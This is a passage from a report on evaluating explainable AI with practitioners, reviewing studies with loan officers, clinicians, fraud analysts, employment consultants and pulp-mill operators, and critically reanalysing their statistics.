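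Such a study needs many more nurses than a workshop does. If each nurse judges 20 cases, the advice will be wrong in four, and she might start with the right answer in three of those. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 60 to 40 percent, the researchers would need about 95 such decisions, or 32 nurses, in each group. They would need more if some nurses are generally more stubborn than others, because one nurse's decisions would then not be independent.

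## Useful for what: purposes and daily work

An explanation is useful for a purpose if it helps someone do that thing better. In this report's examples, people have five main purposes: deciding a case, checking a model, contesting a decision, justifying it to someone else, and learning about the field. An experiment on which patients to admit can show whether an explanation helps nurses with that decision, but not whether it would help an engineer find faults in the model or a patient's family challenge the decision.

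### One loan refusal, five purposes

Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 20 percent, and the model gives one applicant 28 percent. Her SHAP chart starts at the average of 12 percent. It adds 9 points for a short credit history, 6 for existing debts and 4 for her postcode, and subtracts 3 for a steady job.

A loan officer who has to justify the refusal to the applicant can use this chart. If the scores are faithful, they give her the main reasons in order. The chart is less helpful if she has to decide whether to overrule the model. She may know that the applicant recently moved from abroad and had a long credit history there, but the chart doesn't show how often the model is wrong about such people.

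Someone checking the model would notice the postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity or income, but would need many more charts to find out whether the model treats some neighbourhoods unfairly. The applicant could contest the refusal if the bank had recorded her debts wrongly. If the data are correct, the chart gives her few grounds to contest it, and the legal experts who judged a similar chart disagreed about whether it would help. A trainee who wants to learn about lending might conclude that short credit histories cause defaults, which the chart doesn't establish.

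If the bank asked its staff whether the chart was useful, people who write refusal letters might say yes and people who review borderline cases might say no, and both could be right.

### How priorities change with the purpose

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed two groups about what makes a good explanation: 35 specialists in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for each of several purposes. The table gives the combined averages for some of the criteria and purposes.

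| Criterion | Deciding a case | Auditing a model | Learning about a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Easy to understand | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Complete | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Consistent for similar cases | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Agrees with what the user already knows | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The importance of completeness varied the most between purposes. A loan officer with a customer waiting can probably ignore the small contributions, but an auditor can't, because one of them may be the postcode. A chart of the five largest SHAP scores therefore suits the officer better than the auditor. But it doesn't show how certain the model is, which participants rated highest for deciding a case.

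Participants rated plausibility, the last row of the table, among the least important criteria for every purpose. Yet when Han and colleagues used chest X-rays to test doctors, a plausible map raised the doctors' trust even when they had been told it was unfaithful. The two studies involved different people, but together they suggest that asking people what matters to them is a poor way to find out what influences them.

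The two groups also disagreed about some features. For deciding a case, the specialists rated the ability to ask follow-up questions highest, while the crowd workers ranked it seventh. A developer who consulted only specialists might build a chatbot that users didn't particularly want.

These are opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly between five applications, including loans and medical diagnosis. But with only about seven specialists per application, this is weak evidence that a bank and a hospital need the same things. The purposes in the survey did not include contesting a decision.

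### Nine infants and a prediction graph

The Norwegian team that built the cerebral-palsy model learned what clinicians needed by watching them use its predictions. Sporsem and colleagues followed the team and three clinicians for 18 months. Specialists can usually diagnose cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old, but treatment works better if it starts before six months. About nine in ten children in the screening programme don't have the condition, so a reliable early prediction could also spare many families years of worry.

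The model estimates the risk from a three-minute video of the infant. The team first tried to explain the model with established methods, but the explanations did not satisfy the clinicians. The developers then built an application that displayed only the overall risk. The hospital let them test it on up to ten infants, and they recruited nine. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment.

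The clinicians had little to say about the first prediction. The second gave a risk of 1 percent for an infant they wanted to examine again, and a specialist asked what the model had seen. The developers spent three days watching the clinicians work rather than responding with a heat map. During that time, one clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and her two colleagues did not. She replayed a ten-second clip, pointing at the screen but explaining very little, and after the third replay both colleagues agreed. The developers realised that clinicians might be able to check a prediction the same way if they knew which parts of the video to replay.

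For the third infant, they added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window. The overall risk was 8 percent, but the line rose above the model's cut-off of 35 percent near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," the specialist said. The clinicians used the graph in much the same way for most of the remaining infants, and broadly agreed with the predictions.

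The exception was Infant 8, for whom the model predicted a 76 percent risk while the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She rewatched the video and carried out a standard assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

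The graph worked well for these clinicians because they already settled disagreements by replaying video. However, it shows only when the predicted risk was high, just as a saliency map shows only where a model's output is sensitive. The clinicians themselves inferred that the clenched fist explained the high prediction, but the model may have responded to something else in those seconds, such as camera movement. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that the graph could create an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians believe that the model reasons as they do and check it less carefully.

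### Trust without evidence of better decisions

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the system once they could evaluate its predictions against their own assessments. The observations support this for three clinicians at one hospital, but they don't show that the graph improved decisions. The clinicians had already made their treatment decisions, and the paper does not report the children's later diagnoses. The closer monitoring of infant 8 may have been a sensible precaution or may have worried the parents for no reason.

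Nine infants would have been too few anyway to show whether the graph helped clinicians find a child with cerebral palsy they would otherwise have missed. If each infant had a one in ten chance of having the condition, the chance that none of them had it, leaving clinicians no case to find, would be $0.9^9$, or about 39 percent.

The study is also limited evidence against attribution methods. The paper says such methods did not satisfy the clinicians, but it doesn't describe a test in which the same clinicians judged the same infants with a heat map and with the graph. No one compared the graph with the overall risk alone, either. A risk of 76 percent alone might have been enough to make the specialist watch the video again.

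### Evaluative AI

Sporsem and colleagues derive the idea of "evaluative requirements" from this case. These requirements specify what evidence a system must show and what users must be able to do with it, so that users can form and test their own hypotheses and compare the output with their own assessment. For the hospital, one requirement might be that clinicians can select any part of the video, see its predicted risk and replay it.

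Most explainable systems recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that this leaves people with little to work with when they disagree, and encourages them either to follow the system blindly or to ignore it. He proposes evaluative AI, which instead provides evidence for and against the options a person is considering, and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them. For a suspicious patch of skin, it might list several plausible conditions with the evidence for and against each.

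Miller's argument separates two questions. A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis has to judge what is wrong with the patient and whether the system's reasoning is sound. An attribution chart mainly helps the doctor judge the reasoning, while evidence about competing diagnoses helps the doctor decide what is wrong. Weighing that evidence takes more time and effort, so Miller recommends the approach for less frequent decisions with significant consequences, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It would suit the cerebral-palsy clinic better than a fraud team with hundreds of transactions to review.

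Miller describes two imaginary friends, one who always gives an opinion and defends it, and one who only gives feedback on your ideas. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose the first. Their preference is weak evidence of which friend would improve their decisions. Miller cites an experiment in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were the ones participants liked least, perhaps because they demanded more thought.

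The prediction graph fits the proposal only partly. It accompanied a single risk score, and the system showed no separate evidence against that score. The clinicians formed their own opinions first because the hospital made this a condition of the test. In routine use, they might open the prediction before examining the infant and anchor on it.

Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that it improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the AI compared with recommendations, although people were slightly more likely to reject correct advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy. Its 290 lay participants decided whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time,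 and some explored evidence without a recommendation.

Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. They used two quantities from signal detection theory,

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes a person detects, $F$ is the share of absent themes the person wrongly accepts, and $Z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the ability to tell the two apart. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold for saying yes, and a lower value means that the person needs less evidence.

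Suppose one person detects 69 percent of the real themes and accepts 31 percent of the absent ones, while another detects 84 percent and accepts 50 percent. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. If half the themes are real, their accuracy is also similar, at 69 and 67 percent. But the second person's threshold is −0.5 instead of 0, so they would make many more false accusations if the task were to identify suspects.

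Compared with having no AI, recommendations alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Participants who explored evidence this way averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only recommendations.

The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't always harmful. The baseline threshold was 1.16, so participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. In screening for cerebral palsy, a lower threshold would mean more unnecessary follow-up examinations but fewer missed cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a hospital would have to decide that before choosing a design.

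### Explanations for an employment office

Consultants at Estonia's unemployment insurance fund needed explanations mainly to justify predictions to their clients. Since 2020, the fund has used a tool called OTT to predict whether an unemployed person will find work within 180 days. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with five women who used OTT. The participants described a typical working day, listed problems with the tool and drew new displays on paper.

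The consultants rarely used OTT's information when talking to clients. One said that presenting a prediction she couldn't explain would make a bad impression. In two separate groups, the consultants designed explanations in text rather than graphics, because their software already showed them plenty of graphics and because they could easily transfer text to a client's action plan. They wanted explanations to appear only when they clicked on a factor, along with suggestions they could add to the plan. They also wanted to be able to correct the tool when it lacked important information about a client.

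The suggestions are the riskiest part of this design. In one of the sample texts, a client in a rural area has no driving licence and therefore has fewer workplaces within reach. This explanation is sensible, but OTT did not necessarily learn it. People with licences may also find work sooner because they have more money or more help from their families. If the tool recommended driving lessons based on its prediction, a client could spend months getting a licence that made little difference.

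Weitz and colleagues did not test the paper designs. To find out whether the suggestions helped, the fund would have to compare employment among clients who received them with employment among similar clients who did not. Asking the consultants whether they liked the text would not be enough, since they already thought OTT worked well, partly because its predictions usually matched their own judgement.

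### Predictions at a pulp mill

Operators at a pulp mill rejected features that would have helped a model's developers but not the operators themselves. The operators try to control the kappa value, a measure of how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues wanted operators to correct a model that forecasts this value (*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, 2025). The researchers interviewed five operators, held design sessions with six and tested a prototype with three others. The operators had used an earlier interface whose feedback feature was unsuccessful.

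In the design sessions, operators changed or discarded the researchers' sketches. Several objected to rating the model's predictions. One said it might be fun at first, but she would tire of it because she got no direct benefit. They also rejected a competitive scoring system because they were all working towards the same goal. They preferred a graph that would let them add a planned adjustment, or a condition such as moisture in the wood, and see how the forecast changed. This would give the model information it lacked, and the operators could use the result immediately.

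The three operators who tried the prototype liked this idea. One said they currently have to guess what an adjustment will do. This is good evidence that operators want to ask "what if" questions, but it doesn't show that the model can be used to answer them.

A model can forecast well without correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. For example, if operators usually add alkali when the kappa value is too high, the model could learn to associate extra alkali with high values, even though alkali removes lignin and lowers them. The graph would then show the kappa value rising after the adjustment that would actually lower it. The graph could also end too early to show an adjustment's effect, because the forecast covers 90 minutes and adjustments often take several hours to have an effect. The operators could not discover either problem because the prototype used hypothetical scenarios.

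The final design also lets operators choose between several forecasting models and treats their choices as feedback. If they choose whichever forecast matches their expectations, the system will favour plausible models over accurate ones. The mill could check this by comparing every model's forecasts with the kappa values it later measures.

### What repeated contact adds

The developers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from a single session at the Norwegian hospital. After the first infant, they might have decided that clinicians didn't need explanations. One workshop covering three of the nine infants, chosen at random, would have had only a one in three chance of including infant 8, the only case of serious disagreement.

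Repeated visits also reveal needs that people find hard to describe. The Estonian consultants used OTT regularly, but one found it difficult to give an example of the explanation she wanted. Another said they used it every day without analysing what needed improving.

Only later visits can show whether people keep using a feature once it is no longer new. At the hospital, the developers could record how often clinicians replay the parts of the video with a high predicted risk. If the clinicians replayed fewer parts each month but accepted just as many predictions, their growing trust might mean that they had stopped checking. Hashmati and colleagues likewise recommend long-term evaluations for the pulp mill.

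But people who help design a system over many months may become reluctant to criticise it, especially when developers have built what they asked for. The pulp-mill researchers reduced this problem by testing their prototype with operators who had not taken part in the earlier stages. A team can therefore develop a display with the same few practitioners and test it with new ones.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports the design of a system for medical emergencies and an online experiment with 35 care providers from six hospital systems. Each provider judged simulated cases without AI, with a display that summarised information, and with a display that also made recommendations. The researchers chose difficult cases, where the display was most likely to affect decisions about blood transfusions and brain surgery.

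## Experiments with fraud analysts

Fraud review suits controlled experiments better than most professional work does, because analysts make many short decisions and the merchant later learns which orders were fraudulent. Three studies between 2021 and 2026 used this advantage to test whether explanations improve decisions. Researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, took part in all three, so the studies are not independent of one another.

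The first two experiments concerned the same online merchant. Its model scores every order from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. Software approves orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the roughly 15 percent in between. An analyst sees the addresses, the items, the location of the customer's internet connection and the card's history, and then approves or declines the order. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the merchant refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. If the analyst declines a genuine order, the merchant may lose the sale and the customer.

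### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to review 1,300 past transactions, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts first reviewed 200 using only the transaction data, then another 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 with each of three attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

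Adding the score cut the analysts' average time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but it also lowered their accuracy from 62.0 to 51.0 percent. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 56.5 and 59.7 percent. All three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, as stated in the paper's summary, but none of the gains was statistically significant. A later paper on the same task wrongly describes the increase as significant.

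Part of the fall in accuracy came from the choice of cases. The published error rates imply that 46 percent of the transactions in the first condition were fraudulent, compared with 53 percent in the second. The analysts approved most transactions in both, which works better when there is less fraud. If exactly half the transactions in each condition had been fraudulent, the published error rates would have given a fall in accuracy from 60.1 to 52.7 percent. The gain from SHAP would also have been smaller, at 6.8 points instead of 8.7.

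The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 percent. Yet accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. This may mean that the analysts made little use of the specific features listed, although 300 transactions per method are too few to detect a modest difference.

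### When better accuracy costs more money

Accuracy counts a missed fraud of $20 the same as one of $2,000, and treats a missed fraud as no worse than a declined sale. For a second experiment, published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\alpha \sum_{\text{approved frauds}} v_i \;+\; (\beta + \delta\lambda) \sum_{\text{declined genuine orders}} v_i}{(1+\lambda) \sum_{\text{all genuine orders}} v_i}$$

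Here $v_i$ is the value of an order, and $\alpha$ is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of that value. The researchers set $\alpha$ at 3 and assumed that a genuine customer's future purchases are worth three times the current order ($\lambda = 3$). They also assumed that a declined customer has a 50 percent chance of abandoning the purchase ($\beta = 0.5$) and a 10 percent chance of never returning ($\delta = 0.1$). Wrongly declining a $100 order therefore costs $50 plus a tenth of $300, or $80, while missing a $100 fraud costs $300.

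Suppose analysts review 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent, first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds approved | 6 | 10 |
| Genuine orders declined | 14 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Loss | $2,920 | $3,400 |
| Regret | 8.6% | 10.0% |

The explanation raises accuracy by five points but costs the merchant another $480, because the four errors it adds cost more than the nine it prevents. If one of those four frauds had been for $1,000, the merchant would have lost a further $2,700. An analyst who approved all 100 orders without reviewing them would also be 85 percent accurate, with a regret of 13.2 percent.

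The result depends on the weights. If a missed fraud cost less than 1.8 times the value of the order, the explanation in this example would save money. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose their weights after the experiment, from sales data and the analysts' advice, and had no data showing which declined customers paid another way and which gave up. They therefore repeated the analysis with other plausible weights, including a cost for missed fraud of one to six times the order's value. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between conditions. A team planning such a study can avoid suspicion of choosing favourable weights by agreeing on them with the merchant beforehand.

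### The 2024 experiment

The same three analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. This time 15 percent were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real review queue. Analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but take ten minutes. Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features from the model's data, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

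| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Average time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
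| Data, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

The score raised accuracy significantly but hardly changed regret, because it mainly helped analysts avoid declining genuine orders, the cheaper error. It also saved 28 seconds per transaction. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9 to 2.2 percent of orders, at ten minutes per escalation.

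None of the three explanation methods significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 16 and 14 seconds. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret of all seven conditions, the same pattern as in the worked example.

The analysts were more confident when they had explanations. They gave the highest confidence rating to 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Confidence was lower with the placebos, so the analysts apparently recognised that these explanations were worse. Yet regret was about the same with the placebos as with the real explanations. Confidence ratings alone would have shown a clear advantage for the real explanations that did not appear in the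 merchant's results.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they ignored explanations that did not make sense, while another said they checked them carefully. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some analysts checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would at work, which could explain part of the delay. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier transactions.

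### How much the null result rules out

Amarasinghe and colleagues fairly report finding no evidence that the explanations were useful for this task. Chen and Talwalkar, two members of the same team, went further in 2023, concluding that existing methods "are not useful for decision-making". Results from three analysts at one merchant cannot support such a general claim, even when combined with Chen and Talwalkar's peer-review study.

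The experiment could also have missed sizeable effects on fraud detection, because each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49 percent of them with the score alone and 38 to 41 percent with the real explanations, but even this drop was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) only for decision time, so they do not show how large a change in regret they could have detected.

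The order of the conditions also complicates the comparison. All three analysts started with the data alone, then saw the score, and then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Practice may therefore explain some of the time saved with the score, and SHAP may have been slow partly because it was new. Analysts declined 17.0 percent of orders with the score alone but 12.2 to 15.5 percent in the five later conditions, including those with placebos. They may have become more lenient because they were shown an explanation, whatever it contained, or because they had reviewed more orders by then.

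It's harder to explain why the score reduced accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the changes in design, and suggest in their preprint that a sample that was half fraud may have clashed with what analysts expected from their work. That is plausible, since the analysts caught no more than 36 percent of the frauds in any condition in 2021. But if we apply the 2021 error rates to the new fraud rate of 15 percent, the score still lowers accuracy, from 77 to 72 percent. So the analysts must have used the score differently the second time, unless the difference was due to chance. They had also seen such scores in the first experiment, so experience may have helped.

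### Eight versions of SHAP and 37 participants

The third study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), had many more participants. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. The summary mentions "professional analysts", but according to the appendices, only five participants were professional fraud analysts. Only one of the five datasets concerned fraud, and the others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. No more than 38 percent of participants claimed to know the subject of any one dataset, while about half rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The results are therefore largely evidence about technically trained people doing unfamiliar tasks.

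Participants saw a case's data and the model's score, usually with a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences describing them. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers compared eight variants of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. A control condition had no explanation.

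The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Variant | Replacement for an unknown feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value within a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
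| Marginal | Values taken together from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately from other cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with certain predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The choice of replacement values can substantially affect how clear the chart seems. If people called the average explanation clear 70 percent of the time, they would call the zero-baseline version clear 57 percent of the time and the joint-marginal version 78 percent.

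None of the accuracy results was significant, but they are too imprecise to rule out modest effects that would matter to a bank or merchant. For the conditional variant, the standard error gives a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with this variant could be between 73 and 85 percent. For the joint-marginal variant, the upper limit would be about 87 percent.

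Confidence rose most with the conditional variant, which had an odds ratio of 1.58. If analysts were strongly confident in 40 percent of their decisions without an explanation, that ratio would raise the share to 51 percent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence. All eight estimates are above 1, but given the standard errors, only the four for the conditional, counterfactual, mean-baseline and filtered conditional variants can be distinguished from no effect.

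The two variants with the largest effects on confidence also had the least accurate charts. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values, then checked the estimates against a slower, more precise calculation of the same variant. The estimate and the precise calculation had the same top feature in only 63 percent of cases for the conditional variant and 53 percent for the counterfactual variant, compared with 80 to 90 percent for the other six. Participants could not have known this, so their confidence did not indicate whether a chart had the right feature at the top.

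### Computed scores and what people found clear

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether computed measures of explanation quality predict people's ratings. The measures included deletion AUC, which tests faithfulness, and sparsity, which is how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence after controlling for case difficulty and participant experience, and greater sparsity was associated with lower confidence.

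Some of the best-scoring variants were among the least clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion AUC and the lowest clarity. The filtered conditional variant was the sparsest and did best on insertion AUC, a similar test that adds features back instead of removing them, but participants found it the second most confusing. The clearest variant, joint-marginal, tied for worst on insertion AUC.

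This is good evidence that a developer can't use these scores to predict which explanation people will find clear. It is weaker evidence that the scores are flawed, since there is little reason to expect a test of faithfulness to track clarity. The researchers recommend reserving such measures for finding faults in explanations.

The sparsity result does not show whether people prefer shorter explanations, because every chart showed four features and a sparse explanation was therefore no shorter on the screen than any other. The summary also describes computed scores as unrelated to "decision utility", but the researchers used them to predict only clarity and confidence. To support the broader claim, they would have to test whether the scores predict accuracy or the cost of errors.

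### Confidence and automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. The risk is real, but they do not report whether explanations made participants follow wrong scores more often.

Average accuracy cannot settle this, because people who start to follow more of both the right and wrong advice can make as many errors as before.

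Participants in the study were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have been following the score, but cases that mislead a model are often hard for people too. The odds ratio covers reviews both with and without explanations, so it does not measure the effect of the explanations.

The researchers have published their review records, including the model's predictions, the participants' decisions and any explanation shown. Other researchers could use these records to compare how often participants followed wrong scores with and without an explanation. But they could not tell which participants had abandoned a correct judgement, because participants saw the score from the start and decided only once.

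## Experiments with clinicians

Medical researchers have tested whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice, which the fraud studies could not show, by controlling when the AI was wrong. Explanations improved decisions in some of these experiments, but the average gain over showing the AI's advice alone is small. In one large study, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

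### Separating the advice from the explanation

A study that includes only correct advice can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one, because anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their accuracy. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians correct advice for every X-ray. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and accompanied by markings on the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a significant improvement for internal and emergency medicine physicians but only a slight one for radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit but tested only correct advice, which it lists as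 a limitation.

An AI system's explanation can be right or wrong independently of its advice. The system might correctly report pneumonia but describe a shadow that isn't there, or wrongly report pneumonia while accurately describing a shadow that has another cause. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) names the four combinations.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
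| **Explanation is mostly right** | Convincing: it gives good reasons to accept good advice | Misleading: it makes bad advice look sound |
| **Explanation is mostly wrong** | Confusing: it gives people a reason to reject good advice | Revealing: its mistakes may expose the bad advice |

"Right" here means that the explanation's clinical content is correct, not that the explanation is faithful.

The cleanest way to isolate an explanation's effect is to change the explanation while keeping the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this type. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contribution scores among the features, then showed the scores and the recommended insulin dose to physicians, who did not know that the explanations were faulty. Kayser and colleagues instead selected cases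 in which a real system had produced better or worse explanations.

### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 healthcare practitioners, from medical students to radiology residents. All had passed a short test on reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a saliency map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

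The advice was right 70 percent of the time in every condition. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same image model made all the predictions. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports, so they had the tone and vocabulary of a real report. Three experienced radiologists decided which advice was right and rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. They agreed only moderately about which findings were present (kappa of 0.45 to 0.50), so some of the "wrong" advice may have been debatable.

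Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. When the advice was right but the explanation was relatively poor, they were more accurate with text alone than with either of those displays, by 5.7 and 6.6 points. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 percent for the other displays.

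These effects can cancel out because most of the advice was correct. If a display raised accuracy by three percentage points on the 70 percent of cases with correct advice and lowered it by seven on the other 30 percent, overall accuracy would not change.

The effect of an explanation also depended on its quality. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality did not match that of the advice, which made them either misleading or confusing. In these cases, combining text and map lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

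When the explanation was convincing or revealing, text and a map together did 6.3 points better than no explanation, 4.5 better than a map alone and 7.1 better than text alone. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 4.3 points from the combination and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Participants may have noticed when the text described one part of the lung and the map highlighted another, which would be a useful warning.

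This result is hard to turn into a design rule because nobody knows at the time of use whether the advice is right, so a developer can't choose which explanations to show on that basis. Making every explanation more accurate would help people accept good advice but would also make bad advice more convincing. Clinicians need explanations that look worse when the model is wrong.

The finding about text alone also needs replication. Some effects lost significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, although combining text with a map still had a significant benefit when the explanation fitted the advice. The researchers also didn't randomly assign good and bad explanations to the same image, so images with misleading explanations may have differed in other ways, such as by being harder to read.

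### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. The study, as described in The Hospitalist, was a randomised web survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

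The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, then six with predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one. Of these clinicians, 226 also saw heat maps, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of that model's heat maps, which highlights signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs.

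| Information shown | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. Without heat maps, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, mostly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. Heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not a significant improvement. If three of the six AI cases used a biased model, each group made at most about 2,000 judgements with it. Even if all of them were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between groups would be about three points. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the heat maps clearly did not restore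 clinicians' accuracy.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage about the counterproductive effects of transparency. This is misleading because accuracy fell further without the heat maps. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) more accurately reports that explanations failed to prevent the harm.

The failure is surprising because, as Jabbour told The Hospitalist, the researchers had designed the maps to make the problem obvious. Doctors in the experiment by Han and colleagues lowered their ratings when a map looked implausible, but they were deciding whether to recommend a model. Jabbour's participants were diagnosing patients, and may have paid more attention to the prediction than to what the map implied about it. Some may not have understood the maps. The researchers note that clinicians with other roles might understand such explanations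 better, and radiologists would be an obvious group to test.

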